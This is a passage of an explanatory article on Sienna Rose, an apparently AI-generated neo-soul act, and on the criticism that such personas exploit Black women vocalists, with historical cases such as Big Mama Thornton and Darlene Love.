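# The criticism that AI soul singers such as Sienna Rose exploit Black women vocalists

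## Who is Sienna Rose, and how is an AI singer made?

Sienna Rose is a musical act on streaming services, presented as a Black woman who sings neo-soul, a style of R&B that emerged in the 1990s and draws on classic soul, jazz and hip-hop. Software almost certainly made the recordings, and no human singer has claimed the voice. In January 2026, three of the act's songs were at once on Viral 50 – USA, a Spotify chart of songs that are spreading quickly, and listeners began to learn that the woman on the covers probably did not exist. An essay published that month on the newsletter platform Substack argued that such acts harm Black vocalists and continue the music industry's exploitation of Black women's voices and images.

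Sienna Rose is an AI music persona, a named singer or band with a face and a biography whose recordings are wholly or mostly machine-generated. Headphonesty's *A Breakout Pop Artist Went Viral With 2.7 Million Fans* (2026) groups it with two earlier acts: Breaking Rust, a country act that reached number one on a Billboard sales chart in November 2025, and Xania Monet, whose creator, the poet Telisha Jones, signed a reported $3 million deal. Jones gave interviews about the work under her own name, but whoever runs Sienna Rose has stayed hidden, and much of the dispute about the act stems from that anonymity.

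### Three faces in one autumn

Most of the catalogue appeared in under ten weeks. According to The Star's *Is your new favourite singer AI?* (2026), the BBC counted at least 45 tracks uploaded between 28 September and 5 December 2025, or about two every three days.

Other counts differ. Consequence's *An AI Artist Has Three Songs in Spotify Viral 50* gives ten albums between September and December. iMusician's *Sienna Rose and the Growing Conversation Around AI Artists*, a blog post by a company that distributes music to streaming services, gives 36 tracks on three EPs (short albums) and one full album. Deletions probably explain most of the gap. Consequence found that someone had removed old albums from Spotify that were still on Tidal, a rival service, so a count across several services would include albums that a later count from one page would miss. Some of the ten "albums" must also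 be very short or repeat songs, because the BBC's 45 songs would average only four or five per album, and Album Blitz's *Sienna Rose* lists nine on *The Shape of Tenderness* alone. The BBC's 45 is the better figure for how many songs the act released, though iMusician's 36 better reflects how many were still available.

The date of the first release is harder to establish. *The Mystery of Sienna Rose*, from the Indonesian news site VOI, dates a debut single called "Light on My Skin" to 9 February 2024. The Star also gives 2024 as the debut year and says people have suspected AI ever since. But the US music site Stereogum, in January 2026, traced the suspicion only to 2025, and Consequence has the persona starting out in September 2025. Uploaders supply the release date, and streaming services sometimes put two performers with the same name on one page, so the 2024 single could be a real early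 upload, a backdated one or somebody else's song. None of these reports describes a portrait, a following or a second release from 2024, and the act the public came to know dates from September 2025.

According to Consequence, the persona was a pale, red-haired woman who played acoustic guitar at the beginning of September. Her hair soon turned brown, and the act found its audience after she had become a Black R&B singer. Old covers on Tidal show these changes. Headphonesty says that the operator erased the white version because it had failed to attract an audience. That fits the order of events, though nobody with inside knowledge has confirmed it. The timing is also unclear, because "Into the Blue", the act's biggest hit, has a release date of September 2025, the same month the redhead appeared.

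The operator replaced the white woman with a Black one and the guitar music with R&B, and then had a hit. Critics have focused on the change of race, but the hit shows only that the combination worked. The listening figures don't show how much of the appeal came from the face and how much from the songs.

### The Golden Globes post and what came after

On 12 January 2026, the American singer and actress Selena Gomez posted pictures from the Golden Globe Awards on Instagram, set to the Sienna Rose song "Where Your Warmth Begins". Listeners began asking online who Sienna Rose was, and within days Gomez or her team removed the song from the post. By then, "Into the Blue", "Safe With You" and "Where Your Warmth Begins" were all on the Viral 50 chart.

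Sienna Rose was probably already popular when Gomez's post made the act notorious. Consequence reported 2.7 million monthly Spotify listeners in the same week as the post, a figure that counts everyone who had played the artist in roughly the previous four weeks. Gomez also used a different song from the act's most-played one, "Into the Blue", which had more than five million streams.

Consequence expected Sienna Rose's audience to shrink as people learned she was AI-generated, as had happened with earlier AI acts, but at first it grew. VOI reported 3.1 million monthly listeners on 18 January, and *Our AI Song Detector confirms Sienna Rose is AI-generated music* (Handy, 2026) put the figure above 4.2 million by 29 January. Some of the new listeners were presumably curious about the controversy.

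By September 2026, Sienna Rose's monthly listeners had fallen to around 438,000, about a tenth of the January peak, according to RouteNote (2026), another distributor. Disgust at the deception may have driven people away, or interest may simply have faded, as it ordinarily does after a viral song, including those by human singers. Nobody has published evidence that would distinguish between these explanations. The profile was still open, with an audience that most unsigned musicians would be glad to have.

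### From a prompt to a playlist

Nobody outside the operation has watched a Sienna Rose song being made, but the general method is well known and needs no studio, band or singer.

Making an AI singer's song starts with a music generator, a model such as Suno's or Udio's that produces a full recording with vocals from a written prompt or lyrics. For a soul song, the operator might ask for a warm female voice, soft drums, electric piano and a slow tempo, and might either write the lyrics or have software generate them. The generator has learned from its training data, a very large body of existing recordings, which sounds tend to go with which descriptions and which sounds tend to follow one another. Whose recordings those are is disputed. The operator listens to each track, discards the ones that fail, changes the prompt and tries again. The human work consists of this selection and any writing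 or editing the operator chooses to do.

The voice in such a track need not belong to a real person, because a model can generate one from patterns in many recordings. A voice clone, by contrast, is synthetic singing made to resemble one identifiable person. Streaming services have treated the two differently. In 2023, Spotify and other platforms took down a song that cloned the voices of Drake and The Weeknd after their label invoked copyright (Michigan Public, 2025). Platforms left up music by The Velvet Sundown, an AI rock band that appeared in June 2025, because it was not pretending to be any existing artist.

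Sienna Rose's voice appears to be generated rather than cloned from a particular singer. Listeners and reviewers compare her style to that of Olivia Dean, Norah Jones and Alicia Keys, who are so different that the comparison hardly suggests a copy of any one voice. The question remains open because Headphonesty, citing *Rolling Stone*, links several of the songs to Broke, a US independent label that also represents Haven, an AI project that used the British singer Jorja Smith's voice without permission. The shared label is not evidence that the Rose songs copy anybody, but it does put the act close to people who have worked with a cloned voice.

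Next the operator needs a face. An image generator can make a portrait from a written description, which is why the persona could change from redhead to brunette to Black woman within a few weeks and at almost no cost. Video takes more work. The operator can generate the whole clip, or lay a generated face over footage of a real woman and keep the room, clothes and movements. 404 Media's *AI influencers are deepfaking their faces onto real women's bodies* describes guides to making AI influencers that recommended the second method, using footage stolen from little-known creators whom viewers were unlikely to recognise. iMusician's blog reports that several TikTok users accused Sienna Rose's operator of doing this, and that one of them posted what they believed was the original woman's video. The blog treats the accusation as unverified.

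The finished songs go to a distributor, a company that delivers recordings to Spotify, Apple Music, Deezer and other streaming services and passes back the royalties. The uploader fills in the artist's name, the titles and the dates, and adds a cover. The biography on Sienna Rose's Spotify profile describes her as a neo-soul singer influenced by the analogue textures of 1960s soul, and Stereogum noted that it did not mention AI.

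Recommendation software then brings the songs to more listeners. When a playlist runs out, Spotify keeps playing songs it predicts the listener will like, and several people discovered Sienna Rose this way. One TikTok user reported listening to Olivia Dean "all the time" and hearing AI artists when the playlists finished. The Star reports Spotify's reply that it neither promotes nor penalises tracks made with AI tools. Even if that is true, the complaint can still hold, because a system that doesn't take into account how a song was made will recommend a good imitation to fans of the singers it resembles. Those plays then lead to more recommendations. iMusician thinks that bots, programs that play songs automatically, supplied the first wave of streams, but offers no evidence.

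This process is cheap enough to repeat. RouteNote points out that a producer who once managed one artist could now run several invented ones in different genres and see which catches on. The three faces of autumn 2025 look much like that experiment, but under a single name.

### Did software make these songs?

The best evidence that Sienna Rose's music is AI-generated comes from Deezer, a French streaming service that has scanned its catalogue for machine-made music since January 2025. Deezer told TechRadar that "the majority of" Sienna Rose's albums carried its AI tag, but TechRadar's article, *We think it's vitally important to be transparent with listeners*, extended this to all of the act's content. Stereogum checked the Deezer pages in mid-January and found a warning on only one album, which also features Let Babylon Burn, a Norwegian act whose own biography mentions "AI-enhanced creativity".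 The warning said that the album "includes tracks detected as AI-generated", so taken alone it might have referred to Let Babylon Burn's songs. Headphonesty later found the tag on every Sienna Rose album.

Deezer's detector identifies AI-generated music by errors that people can't hear. Gabriel Meseguer-Brocal, a senior research scientist at the company, told the BBC that music-generating software introduces these errors as it adds layers and instruments, and that they are "easy to spot if you do a few mathematical operations". One well-understood source is the last stage of generation, when many audio models expand a compressed version of the sound into a full waveform. This can leave faint peaks at regular intervals across the frequencies. A Fourier transform, the standard way of breaking a sound down into its component frequencies, makes these peaks visible. Microphones and mixing desks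 would not be expected to leave the same pattern.

How far to trust a flag depends on a number that the coverage does not give. Deezer says it catches 100 percent of the music that comes from tools such as Suno and Udio. That is a claim about misses. It leaves open how often the detector goes off on a human recording, and a detector that flagged every song in the world would also catch 100 percent of the fakes. Suppose that a share *s* of uploads is machine-made, that the detector catches all of it, and that it wrongly flags a share *f* of human tracks. The chance that a flagged track really is machine-made is then

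*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *f*).

Deezer reported that 34 percent of new uploads in November 2025 were fully AI-generated. With *s* at 0.34, a flag would be right about 98 times in 100 if the detector's false-alarm rate were 1 percent, and about 91 times in 100 even if the rate were 5 percent. Several flagged albums by the same act strengthen the case further, but by less than their number suggests, because a quirk in how a human act records its songs could cause false alarms on all of them.

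Jake Handy, writing for Pex, a company that sells song-identification technology, ran five of the songs through a second detector, Pex's new tool. The songs included "Into the Blue" and "Where Your Warmth Begins". The tool classed all five as AI-made and identified Suno as the probable generator. Handy's post is an advertisement for the tool, gives no error rate, and reports no human-made neo-soul that passed the same test. Deezer also has a commercial interest, since it licenses its detector to other services. Still, the two companies got the same result with separate tools, and Pex's post usefully names individual songs.

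A positive result from an audio detector is evidence about the sound file but shows little else, such as who wrote the words or whether a person sang a rough version that the software then reworked. TechRadar found that some listeners believed Sienna Rose was a real woman who used AI to make her records, a possibility no audio detector could rule out.

The clues that listeners pick up by ear are much weaker. Many heard a faint hiss, which is common in songs from Suno and Udio, but a producer might also add hiss on purpose to make a record recall the 1960s. The drums are even weaker evidence, because the complaints about them contradict each other. Headphonesty describes patterns "looping with mechanical precision", while The Star's listeners hear inconsistent ones. Bland lyrics are common in songs by humans too. LaineyGossip's *Is new artist Sienna Rose real or AI* reports a more specific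 observation by the broadcaster Gemma Cairney, that the voice never departs from the melody towards the end of a song, where soul singers usually let go. This is unusual in soul, though a restrained singer could also sing that way. People are also generally poor at recognizing AI-generated music. In a survey by Deezer and the polling firm Ipsos, 97 percent of listeners could not pick it out.

The pace of release is suspicious but not conclusive. A songwriter with years of unreleased material could put out 45 songs in ten weeks, but a backlog would be unlikely to explain why the singer's face changed twice in that time. Eight of the nine tracks on *The Shape of Tenderness* run between 3:09 and 3:25. Such similar lengths would be expected from software with a default song length, but also from a person writing for playlists.

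The missing life story is stronger evidence, and it has become more convincing with time. In January reporters could find no concerts, interviews or collaborators, and LaineyGossip asked where the old schoolmates were. A few weeks of silence would prove nothing, since an unknown singer can be shy. But by September 2026, when RouteNote revisited the case, the act had been famous for eight months and no performer had come forward. A real singer could have settled the question with one live performance, and would have had millions of listeners as a reason to do so.

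A TikTok account in Sienna Rose's name posted a clip captioned "just had to address this", in which the woman says that she feels real. When TechRadar looked, the clip had 2.3 million views and the account had 3,867 followers. Other posts showed a childhood photograph, an acoustic performance and an appearance on an unnamed podcast with a glassy-eyed host. Captions hinted at a tour in 2026. iMusician examined the clips and found a painting that changed during the shot, nonsense lettering on a jersey dress, and a mouth that opened without forming the words. Faults like these are good evidence that software made or altered the videos. They are only indirect evidence about the songs, since a real singer might use a generated face to hide her identity. But the podcast and the claim to feel real would be a strange way for her to answer people who doubted that she existed.

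The Velvet Sundown showed nearly the same signs in the summer of 2025, with three albums in little more than a month, no earlier trace online and the same hiss. Its profile now describes a "synthetic music project" with human direction. Listeners who took these signs as evidence of AI were right about The Velvet Sundown, though that doesn't prove they are right about Sienna Rose.

The two detectors' results, the faulty videos and the long absence of any singer leave little doubt that the recordings are wholly or largely machine-made. A person may still have written the lyrics, and there is a small chance that the vocals are based on a human voice.

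### Nobody knows who runs it

Whoever chose the songs, deleted the redhead and wrote the captions has not been identified. As of September 2026, RouteNote could describe them only as an unidentified creator or team. The tie to Broke points to a company but doesn't show who typed the prompts, and the album with the Norwegian act is an even weaker lead. The creator's race is therefore unknown. Commentators who assume that a white man is behind Sienna Rose are guessing, as anyone who assumed it was a Black woman would be.

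## What is the case against AI soul singers presented as Black women?

When the Substack essay appeared in January 2026, singers, critics and listeners were raising similar objections to acts like Sienna Rose, and they still are. In November, *The AI Music 'Revolution' Is Getting Stranger by the Day* (Monaheng, 2026) listed digital blackface among the worries about AI music. Digital blackface is when people who are not Black use Black images, voices or speech online for attention or profit.

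Caroline Kwan posted one of the earliest complaints on X on 13 January, a day after Selena Gomez's Golden Globes pictures. She called the affair "deeply insidious", especially because the neo-soul singer D'Angelo had recently died. She described Sienna Rose as a "stolen" and generic "patchwork" of the genres D'Angelo had revolutionised, and as "a modern iteration in a long history" involving Black artists. Music Musings and Such's *Plastic Roses*, which reprints *Rolling Stone UK*'s coverage, reproduces the post.

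The claim that the sound is "stolen" and the appeal to history are separate accusations. The first is about where the sound came from, and it would still apply if the cover art still showed a redhead. The appeal to history depends on what happened in the past and whether the same thing is happening now.

Critics make five main complaints: that the software takes Black singers' work without consent, that its operators wear Black womanhood as a costume, that real singers lose listeners and pay, that the acts mislead their audiences, and that all this repeats an old pattern. Most critics combine several of these complaints, but the evidence for each differs considerably, and a remedy for one may not address another.

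### Taking singers' work

The complaint that AI soul singers take from Black women vocalists rests on three premises: a company trained a music generator on Black singers' recordings, the singers did not agree to this, and a company needs a singer's agreement before using her recordings this way. Defenders of AI music usually dispute the third premise, which is a moral judgement.

BET objects that AI reduces the struggle and culture behind R&B to "data points". The New York University law journal JIPEL quotes an Instagram video in which the R&B singer Kehlani said that people who make songs with AI "don't ever have to credit anyone". SZA, another R&B star, said of AI that it was "happening disproportionately with Black music", according to Skiddle's *SZA criticises AI for “disproportionately” affecting Black music* (2026). Dada (2026) reports in *Black Canadian Artists Are Being Displaced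 By AI* that the rapper Cadence Weapon found 129 of his songs in datasets for training music generators.

This argument applies whatever persona the operator uses. The singers in the training data would have the same grievance if the operator had kept the redhead and made the same songs, but not if they had willingly supplied their recordings. Some musicians do build AI voices from willingly supplied recordings. *When Someone Tells You AI Music Is Inevitable*, by the newsletter writer currincy, discusses Sienna Rose without raising race and describes how Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst built an AI choir by inviting 15 British choirs to sing from a shared songbook.

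The argument also applies to many people besides Black women. D'Angelo, Kwan's example, was a man. To make the complaint specifically about Black women, a critic has to add that their recordings contribute unusually heavily to a song like "Into the Blue". That is plausible, since a generator could hardly learn neo-soul without training on many recordings of Black women, but it is inferred from the genre rather than from anyone's account of the training data.

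### Wearing Black womanhood as a costume

The complaint about impersonation is that people who are not Black women profit from presenting the figure on the cover as a Black woman, and that it is wrong to make money from an identity without having to live with it. The critic Kemi-Olivia Alemoru, whom a University of Edinburgh blog quotes, similarly defines digital blackface as profiting online from closeness to Black identity "without actually having to be Black".

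Lala Noel, a singer with two Junos, Canada's main music awards, told Dada that AI soul is "kind of a modern day minstrel scene". Minstrelsy was a nineteenth-century American stage tradition in which performers, mostly white, wore blackface and caricatured Black people. Noel thinks the AI songs sound formulaic, as if white people were guessing at what a Black person would say or believe.

Presenting an AI singer as a Black woman could be wrong even if no human singer lost a listener and the generator's makers had licensed every recording. Critics of FN Meka, a virtual rapper that Capitol Records signed in 2022 and then dropped, raised two separate worries. According to Hearing Things' *Attention Hip-Hop*, they first objected to "computational blackfishing", the use of software to pass as Black, and later feared that labels might invent artists and do without human ones.

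The criticism of Sienna Rose is weakest on who profits, because nobody knows. Noel says that many of the Black AI acts that quickly become popular "do not have Black people behind them", and Dada offers Sienna Rose as an example of modern minstrelsy, but neither statement can be confirmed for this act while its operator is anonymous. If a Black woman turned out to run it, the complaint about who profits would be much weaker, though the complaint about taking would still stand in full. Barrett Media (2025) defends Xania Monet on similar grounds, describing Telisha Jones as a Black woman using "every available tool to amplify her voice".

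### Drawing listeners and pay away

One X user started listening to Olivia Dean, and within two days Spotify recommended Sienna Rose, who sounded similar but more generic. The user asked whether Spotify was "cloning sound and stealing listeners". *Is This Artist Real?*, in the student newspaper The Corsair, objects that Xania Monet is "taking space" in an industry that often overlooks Black artistry, and recommends three Black women instead, including the synth-pop singer Hemlocke Springs. Essence asks what future Black musicians have when labels sign AI acts alongside them. The loss to human singers may therefore be money, attention or a record deal.

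Some singers think they can compete with AI. Noel notices more competition, "just not human", but thinks real music will stand out, especially live. The Defender Network's report on Eddie Dalton, an AI blues singer who topped an iTunes chart, quotes the vocalist Sha Davis making the same point: "AI can't go live."

The complaint assumes that attention and money are limited, that some of what AI acts receive would otherwise have gone to Black women singers, and that losing it to AI acts is unfair. The last assumption is the hardest to defend, because Olivia Dean must also draw some listeners away from other neo-soul singers, and nobody thinks she wrongs them.

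Critics therefore have to explain why losing to Sienna Rose is different, and they usually draw on another complaint to do so. Dada argues that training on Black art allows companies to replace Black artists with "passable knockoffs", so a singer loses to a rival made from her own work. A critic could instead say that listeners chose the rival under a false impression, or that the industry already underpaid Black women, who can least afford to lose more.

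One could also argue that the competition is unfair even if the AI borrows nothing, because no singer can match an output of 45 songs in ten weeks at almost no cost. But BET compares AI with the drum machines that took work from studio musicians, and few people now think that using a drum machine wrongs a drummer. The argument also applies as much to a white country singer competing with Breaking Rust as to a Black soul singer competing with Sienna Rose.

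### Misleading the audience

Shanina Carmichael, a health advocate, wrote in the Mississippi Free Press that she played Nova Soul, a YouTube act pictured as a Black woman, on repeat for a couple of days. Her children kept asking whether the singer was AI, and she told them no until she searched for the singer and found only a "Nova Soul Music Group". Noel had to tell her grandmother that some new favourites, who sang in the style of Aretha Franklin and Donny Hathaway, were AI.

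This is wrong only if the people behind an act led listeners to believe in a human singer and the listeners had reason to care. The first condition is easy to argue from Sienna Rose's Spotify biography. *Spotify needs to start labeling AI-generated music before it's too late*, Frantz's commentary for the *Los Angeles Times*, quotes its description of Rose as "not just a performer, but a storyteller of the heart". *Rolling Stone UK* quoted the words "an anonymous neo-soul singer". The word "singer" is much harder to defend than "anonymous", which isn't dishonest because plenty of musicians hide their names.

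A white persona could fool people in the same way, so the complaint doesn't depend on race, but race can make it more serious. Carmichael heard "soul and attitude that only a black woman could deliver", and part of what she lost was the belief that she had found someone whose life had something in common with her own.

Frantz wants Spotify to label AI music. A label would deal with the deception, but it wouldn't change which recordings the generator was trained on or how the woman on the cover looks.

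Deception may also hurt singers who lose no listeners to AI acts. Music Musings and Such points out that many new artists have few photographs and little promotion, which now looks suspicious, and raises the concern that people have come to doubt whether newcomers are real. A Black woman with two songs online and no press could have to prove that she is not AI-generated.

### Repeating an old pattern

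The R&B singer Syleena Johnson told Refinery29 that white people once took soul music and made it their own, and AI is "a reintroduction of that through technology". Carmichael writes that Black people "have always faced theft of our ideas and talent", and compares AI to *Get Out*, the 2017 horror film in which white people take over Black bodies. The law professor Funmi Arewa says the digital era has worsened the longstanding exploitation of Black artists, according to Temple Law's *AI can bring the Notorious B.I.G.’s voice back to life*. Arewa was discussing the use of dead artists' voices, where everyone knows whose voice it is.

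The complaint that AI acts repeat a past wrong depends on there being something wrong with the acts themselves. If Sienna Rose turned out to be a project labelled as AI and run by a Black woman who had licensed all her training data, the act would repeat little of that wrong.

Clubbing TV's *Black Women's Voices in House* recounts how, around 1990, the Italian group Black Box used Martha Wash's vocals without credit while a model lip-synced them. Sienna Rose also has a Black woman's face, but the comparison fails in the relevant respect because, as far as anyone knows, she doesn't have any one woman's voice.

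History can change how serious the other wrongs are. Using one recording without payment may matter little to a singer whom the business has otherwise treated well, but it matters more if the business has a habit of not paying people like her.

### Kadish Morris's essay

The poet and critic Kadish Morris presents one of the fullest versions of the case in *Is pop star Sienna Rose really a singer?* (2026), an essay for the British news site The Nerve. She objects mainly to taking, deception and impersonation. She says little about lost income, so the essay is a fair test of how far the case can go without evidence about money.

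On the charge that AI music takes from real artists, Morris writes that AI songs are "often just patchworks of real ones". Kwan used the same word. It is misleading because a generator does not stitch old recordings together. Morris's main example is "I Run", the 2025 dance hit by Haven. Jorja Smith's label, FAMM, accused Haven of leading the public to think that Smith was singing, and complained that AI learns from "the very same creators it intends to replace". In that case a particular singer could say that the voice sounded like hers, but no singer has said so about Sienna Rose, and Morris doesn't explain how the argument applies to Rose.

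Her more original argument contrasts AI with sampling, in which a producer puts part of an existing recording into a new one. Hip-hop producers built much of their music from old funk and soul records. Morris sees sampling as "discovery, taste and homage", because the producer finds a record, chooses a passage and honours its makers by using it. She describes AI-generated music as "wholly detached from music history", with influences that are "opaque and less traceable", and likens it to "reconstituted meat".

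"Wholly detached" can't be right if, as Morris also says, the generators learned from that history. Her stronger point is that nobody can trace the connection. If a producer samples a drum break, the drummer or a keen listener may recognise it, and the recording's owner can ask for credit and money. But no singer can identify her part in "Into the Blue" if the generator learned a little from each of a great many singers. Kehlani also complained about credit, and Morris's point helps explain why it would be so hard to give.

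Sampling hasn't always deserved that compliment, however, because producers have often sampled without asking or paying, and many of the funk and soul musicians whose records they used were Black. Sampling makes credit possible, but many producers did not give it. People who use AI can still exercise taste, for example by throwing away most of what a generator produces. Marist Circle's *AI is Attempting to Kill the Artistry of Music* (2025) describes how Telisha Jones feeds Suno lyrics drawn from her own poems. Morris's worry about music with "little to no process or craft" fits Jones's method badly, though it may fit Sienna Rose's.

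Morris also rejects the defence that AI democratises creativity, because she can't see what "an infinite supply of productivity-driven art" has to do with equality. Her objection addresses only the quantity of art that AI produces. Yams the Playlist's *The AI Gold Rush* reports a better argument for AI, that it gives access to music-making to people who have stories to tell but no studio, no producer and no ability to sing. AI does help those people, but that doesn't settle what anyone owes the singers whose work was used to train the software, and there is no sign that Sienna Rose's operator ever lacked that access.

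She goes further on deception than most people who want AI music labeled. She cites research on how listeners use music to manage their moods and understand themselves, and on how songs become part of memory and identity. With AI, she concludes, "you have no real way of knowing who or what" is providing the soundtrack to your life. The research helps explain why people might care who is singing, but it doesn't show that a song affects them less when the singer isn't a person.

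The remedies in Morris's essay fit this worry best. Morris reports that 500 people marched through London with Pull the Plug, a group concerned about the impact of AI, and then held an assembly. One proposal at the assembly was a "human-made" certificate for creative work, like the one for organic food. An attendee described a consensus that streaming users should hear AI music only if they opt in. Neither measure would pay a singer for the use of her recordings.

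Morris raises race well past the middle of the essay, calling it "the elephant in the room". She finds it "very telling" that the operator replaced the white redhead with a Black woman, but her objection goes beyond the picture. She argues that soul and R&B rest on authenticity because African American communities created them in the 1940s and 1950s while facing oppression, and she finds it "maddening" to see them "turned into mere code". A Black operator would also be turning the music into code, so this objection would hold no matter who runs Sienna Rose. It would also apply to Xania Monet, and it is directed more at machine-made music than at the use of a Black woman's image.

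Critics who make this argument also have to explain why singers born long after the 1950s, many of them outside the United States, can sing soul honestly. The most likely answer is that they learned it from other people, and defenders of AI music have a reply to that.

### What defenders can say

The reply is that all musicians learn by imitating others. Yams the Playlist gives the examples of Prince, who studied James Brown, and Beyoncé, who has cited Michael Jackson as an influence. Nobody expects a young singer to ask permission before learning from a record. On this argument, software should be allowed to do the same, which would remove the moral basis for the complaint about taking.

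currincy has an answer involving a fiddle tune. By the time "Billy in the Lowground" reached the Kentucky fiddler Darley Fulks, oral tradition had so warped it that he recorded it as "Billy Lost in the Lowland". Tunes like this come from "collective human imagination", currincy writes, whereas AI music comes from machines that our history has shaped for somebody else's profit. That describes a difference without quite saying why it matters, since record companies have made money from tradition for a long time.

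Two practical differences between a person and a generator are easier to defend. A person can study only so many singers, over years, while a generator is trained on an enormous number of recordings and then produces songs for anyone who asks. A person who learns a style also usually joins the musicians who play it. She hires them, tours with them, mentions them in interviews and becomes someone others can learn from, none of which a generator does. These differences don't prove that a company needs consent, but they are reason enough not to assume that the freedom people have always had to learn from each other extends to a commercial product.

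The reply also depends on imitation among humans being innocent, which critics who appeal to history deny. Cybernetic Forests' *Automating the Delta Blues* cites Elvis Presley, who immersed himself in Black music in Memphis and made his own version of it. It also cites Jalaiah Harmon, a 14-year-old in Georgia whose Renegade dance spread across TikTok in 2020 while a white teenager with a far larger following got the credit. Even where the learning is innocent, as when Prince studied James Brown and then performed as himself, it has no bearing on the objections about impersonation and deception.

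Defenders can also point out that Sienna Rose copies no identifiable person. Freeform Portland's *Putting the “Ban” in Bandcamp* adds Cleo Sol and Jorja Smith to the singers whom people hear in the voice, which suggests a blend. This is a good answer to anyone who calls the act a voice clone, and it distinguishes Sienna Rose from "I Run", whose makers re-recorded the vocal with the singer Kaitlin Aragon after Smith's label sent takedown notices. But using many singers' recordings without permission isn't obviously better than using one singer's. Copying no one in particular also doesn't excuse presenting the act as a Black woman. Minstrel performers didn't need to portray a specific person to caricature Black people as a group.

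Many listeners liked the songs. LaineyGossip called them "pretty decent" at first listen, Carmichael loved Nova Soul, and even currincy didn't hate "Into the Blue", though one listen was enough. This counts against BET's claim that no machine can replicate heartbreak, joy or rage, if the test is what listeners feel. But it doesn't show that singers consented to the use of their recordings, and songs people enjoy are more likely to draw listeners away from Olivia Dean. One X user gave Sienna Rose ten out of ten and wrote "ma'am come and get your flowers". That user was praising a woman who almost certainly does not exist, which lends some support to the complaint about deception.

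## How has the music business used Black women's voices and images before?

Critics who say Sienna Rose repeats history usually have particular records in mind, most often from the 1950s or the dance-music boom around 1990. Refinery29 likens AI music to the white covers of songs by Little Richard, Big Mama Thornton, Chuck Berry and the Supremes. It lists Phil Collins among the white acts of the 1950s and 1960s, but he recorded the Supremes' "You Can't Hurry Love" in 1982, and his version earned royalties for the song's three Black writers. Some of these older cases resemble the use of an AI singer much more than others do.

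Most of these cases share a legal background. American copyright gives rights to whoever wrote a song and, since 1972, to whoever owns the recording. A singer hired for a session is usually neither. The statutes don't mention race, but the law professor K. J. Greene (1998) argued in *Copyright, Culture & (and) Black Music* that these "race-neutral" rules protected Black musicians unequally, because American society didn't give all musicians the same ability to use them. Greene (2008) wrote that Black artists "as a class" went for generations without the benefits of copyright, and found it ironic that record companies were campaigning to tell the public that copying is theft.

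### Big Mama Thornton and "Hound Dog"

Willie Mae "Big Mama" Thornton recorded "Hound Dog" in 1952, according to the US news site The 19th (2023). Jerry Leiber and Mike Stoller, two white songwriters aged 19, had written it for her, though Thornton later said the talking and hollering on the record were her own. Peacock Records, a Houston label owned by Don Robey, who was Black, released the record in 1953, and it spent seven weeks at the top of Billboard's rhythm and blues chart. Thornton said she got one cheque for $500 and never saw another.

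Elvis Presley released his version in 1956. He had learned the song from Freddie Bell and the Bellboys, a white group in Las Vegas that had rewritten some of the words, and his singing doesn't much resemble Thornton's. The Intl Post puts sales at about 500,000 copies for Thornton and more than ten million for Presley, and concludes that the performer's race and the target audience determined what the song was worth. Those figures are hard to trace, and Presley also had national television and a different arrangement. But many radio stations that played him would not have played her, in large part because of race.

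Presley's label broke no law, because once a song had come out on record, anybody could record it again by paying the copyright owner a fixed fee, which was two cents a copy at the time. The publisher and songwriters shared that money. Johnny Otis, who had led the band at Thornton's session, sued for a share of the songwriting, and a federal court in New York rejected his claim in 1957. Thornton had even less basis to sue, because federal copyright did not yet cover sound recordings and has never covered a singer's way of delivering a song.

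In *Blacksound* (2024), the musicologist Matthew Morrison traces American popular music back to minstrelsy and argues that copyright law treated Black performance styles as free for anyone to use, while protecting the people who turned them into published songs.

A white singer's cover can, however, benefit the Black woman who wrote the song. *Lift Ev'ry Voice and Sing* (Wynter, 2024) opens with the white country singer Luke Combs, whose version of "Fast Car" won Song of the Year at the 2023 Country Music Association Awards. Tracy Chapman, who wrote the song, became the first Black songwriter to win the award. Thornton lost out because she owned no part of a song she had made famous.

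As far as anyone has shown, Sienna Rose's songs are new, so no earlier songwriter earns royalties from them. Washington and Lee University's *The "Digital Elvis" Dilemma*, a podcast page from March 2026, applies the Thornton story to AI-generated blues. It describes an "invisibility" problem that may make AI more dangerous than the covers of the 1950s, because the source receives neither money nor a citation. The point about credit seems right, since someone who liked Presley's record could look up the title and find Thornton's, but nothing about "Into the Blue" leads back to a particular singer.

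In other respects "Hound Dog" differs from the Sienna Rose case. Thornton's name was on her own record, and Presley sang as himself. Thornton kept performing under that name, and a photograph in Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *'Elvis' reminds viewers of Big Mama Thornton's blues hits* (2022) shows her on stage at the 1980 Newport Jazz Festival, in a programme devoted to women blues singers. Presley, a white man, took a Black woman's hit to a mass audience in 1956, whereas Sienna Rose's operator replaced a white face with a Black one.

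### Darlene Love and the Crystals

Darlene Love sang "He's a Rebel", which reached number one in November 1962, but the producer Phil Spector credited the record to the Crystals, a Black vocal group signed to his label. Spector wanted to release the song before a rival version came out, and the Crystals were on the other side of the country, so he recorded it in Los Angeles with Love, a session singer then called Darlene Wright, and her group, the Blossoms. He paid Love a flat fee. Members of the Crystals later said they learned of their new hit from the radio, and they then had to perform it on stage.

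Love expected her next recording, "He's Sure the Boy I Love", to come out under her own name, but Spector credited it to the Crystals too. She sued him in the 1990s over unpaid royalties, and in 1997 a New York jury awarded her about $263,000. The award covered only the later years because she had sued too late to recover earlier royalties.

Love's career fits a wider pattern. In *Black Diamond Queens* (2020), the anthropologist Maureen Mahon argues that Black women, including session singers, helped create the sound of rock and roll, but that histories of the music marginalized them.

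"He's a Rebel" is the best older precedent for a producer treating singers as interchangeable. Spector could swap the singers because he controlled the name "the Crystals" and treated it as a brand he could put on any suitable voice. Whoever runs Sienna Rose has even more control, because there is no group waiting in New York and no session singer who might one day ask for royalties.

This example is less useful on race. Spector, who was white, credited one group of Black women with another Black woman's singing, so record buyers were wrong about who the singer was but still knew they were hearing a Black woman.

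### Loleatta Holloway and "Ride on Time"

Loleatta Holloway, a Chicago singer who had started in gospel, worked hard on the vocal that Black Box later sampled. In a 2005 interview published in *Loleatta Holloway* (Brewster, 2018), she recalled singing "Love Sensation" 30 times for its writer and producer, Dan Hartman. She thought the first take was perfect, but Hartman found her voice too clear and wanted it "hard and deep". By the end she was too hoarse to talk. She used coffee and Vicks, a menthol remedy, to get through the long last note, and came back the next evening because Hartman wanted the note longer. Salsoul Records released the song in 1980.

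The Italian DJ Daniele Davoli later bought a 12-inch record of Holloway's vocal without its backing. DJ Mag's *Game Changer* describes how he sampled three snippets, the most his nightclub's sampler could hold, and played them over a piano line. He and two partners, under the name Black Box, turned this into "Ride on Time", Britain's best-selling single of 1989. Katrin Quinol, a model from Guadeloupe, mimed to Holloway's voice on television. Davoli later claimed he had thought Holloway was dead, according to The Independent.

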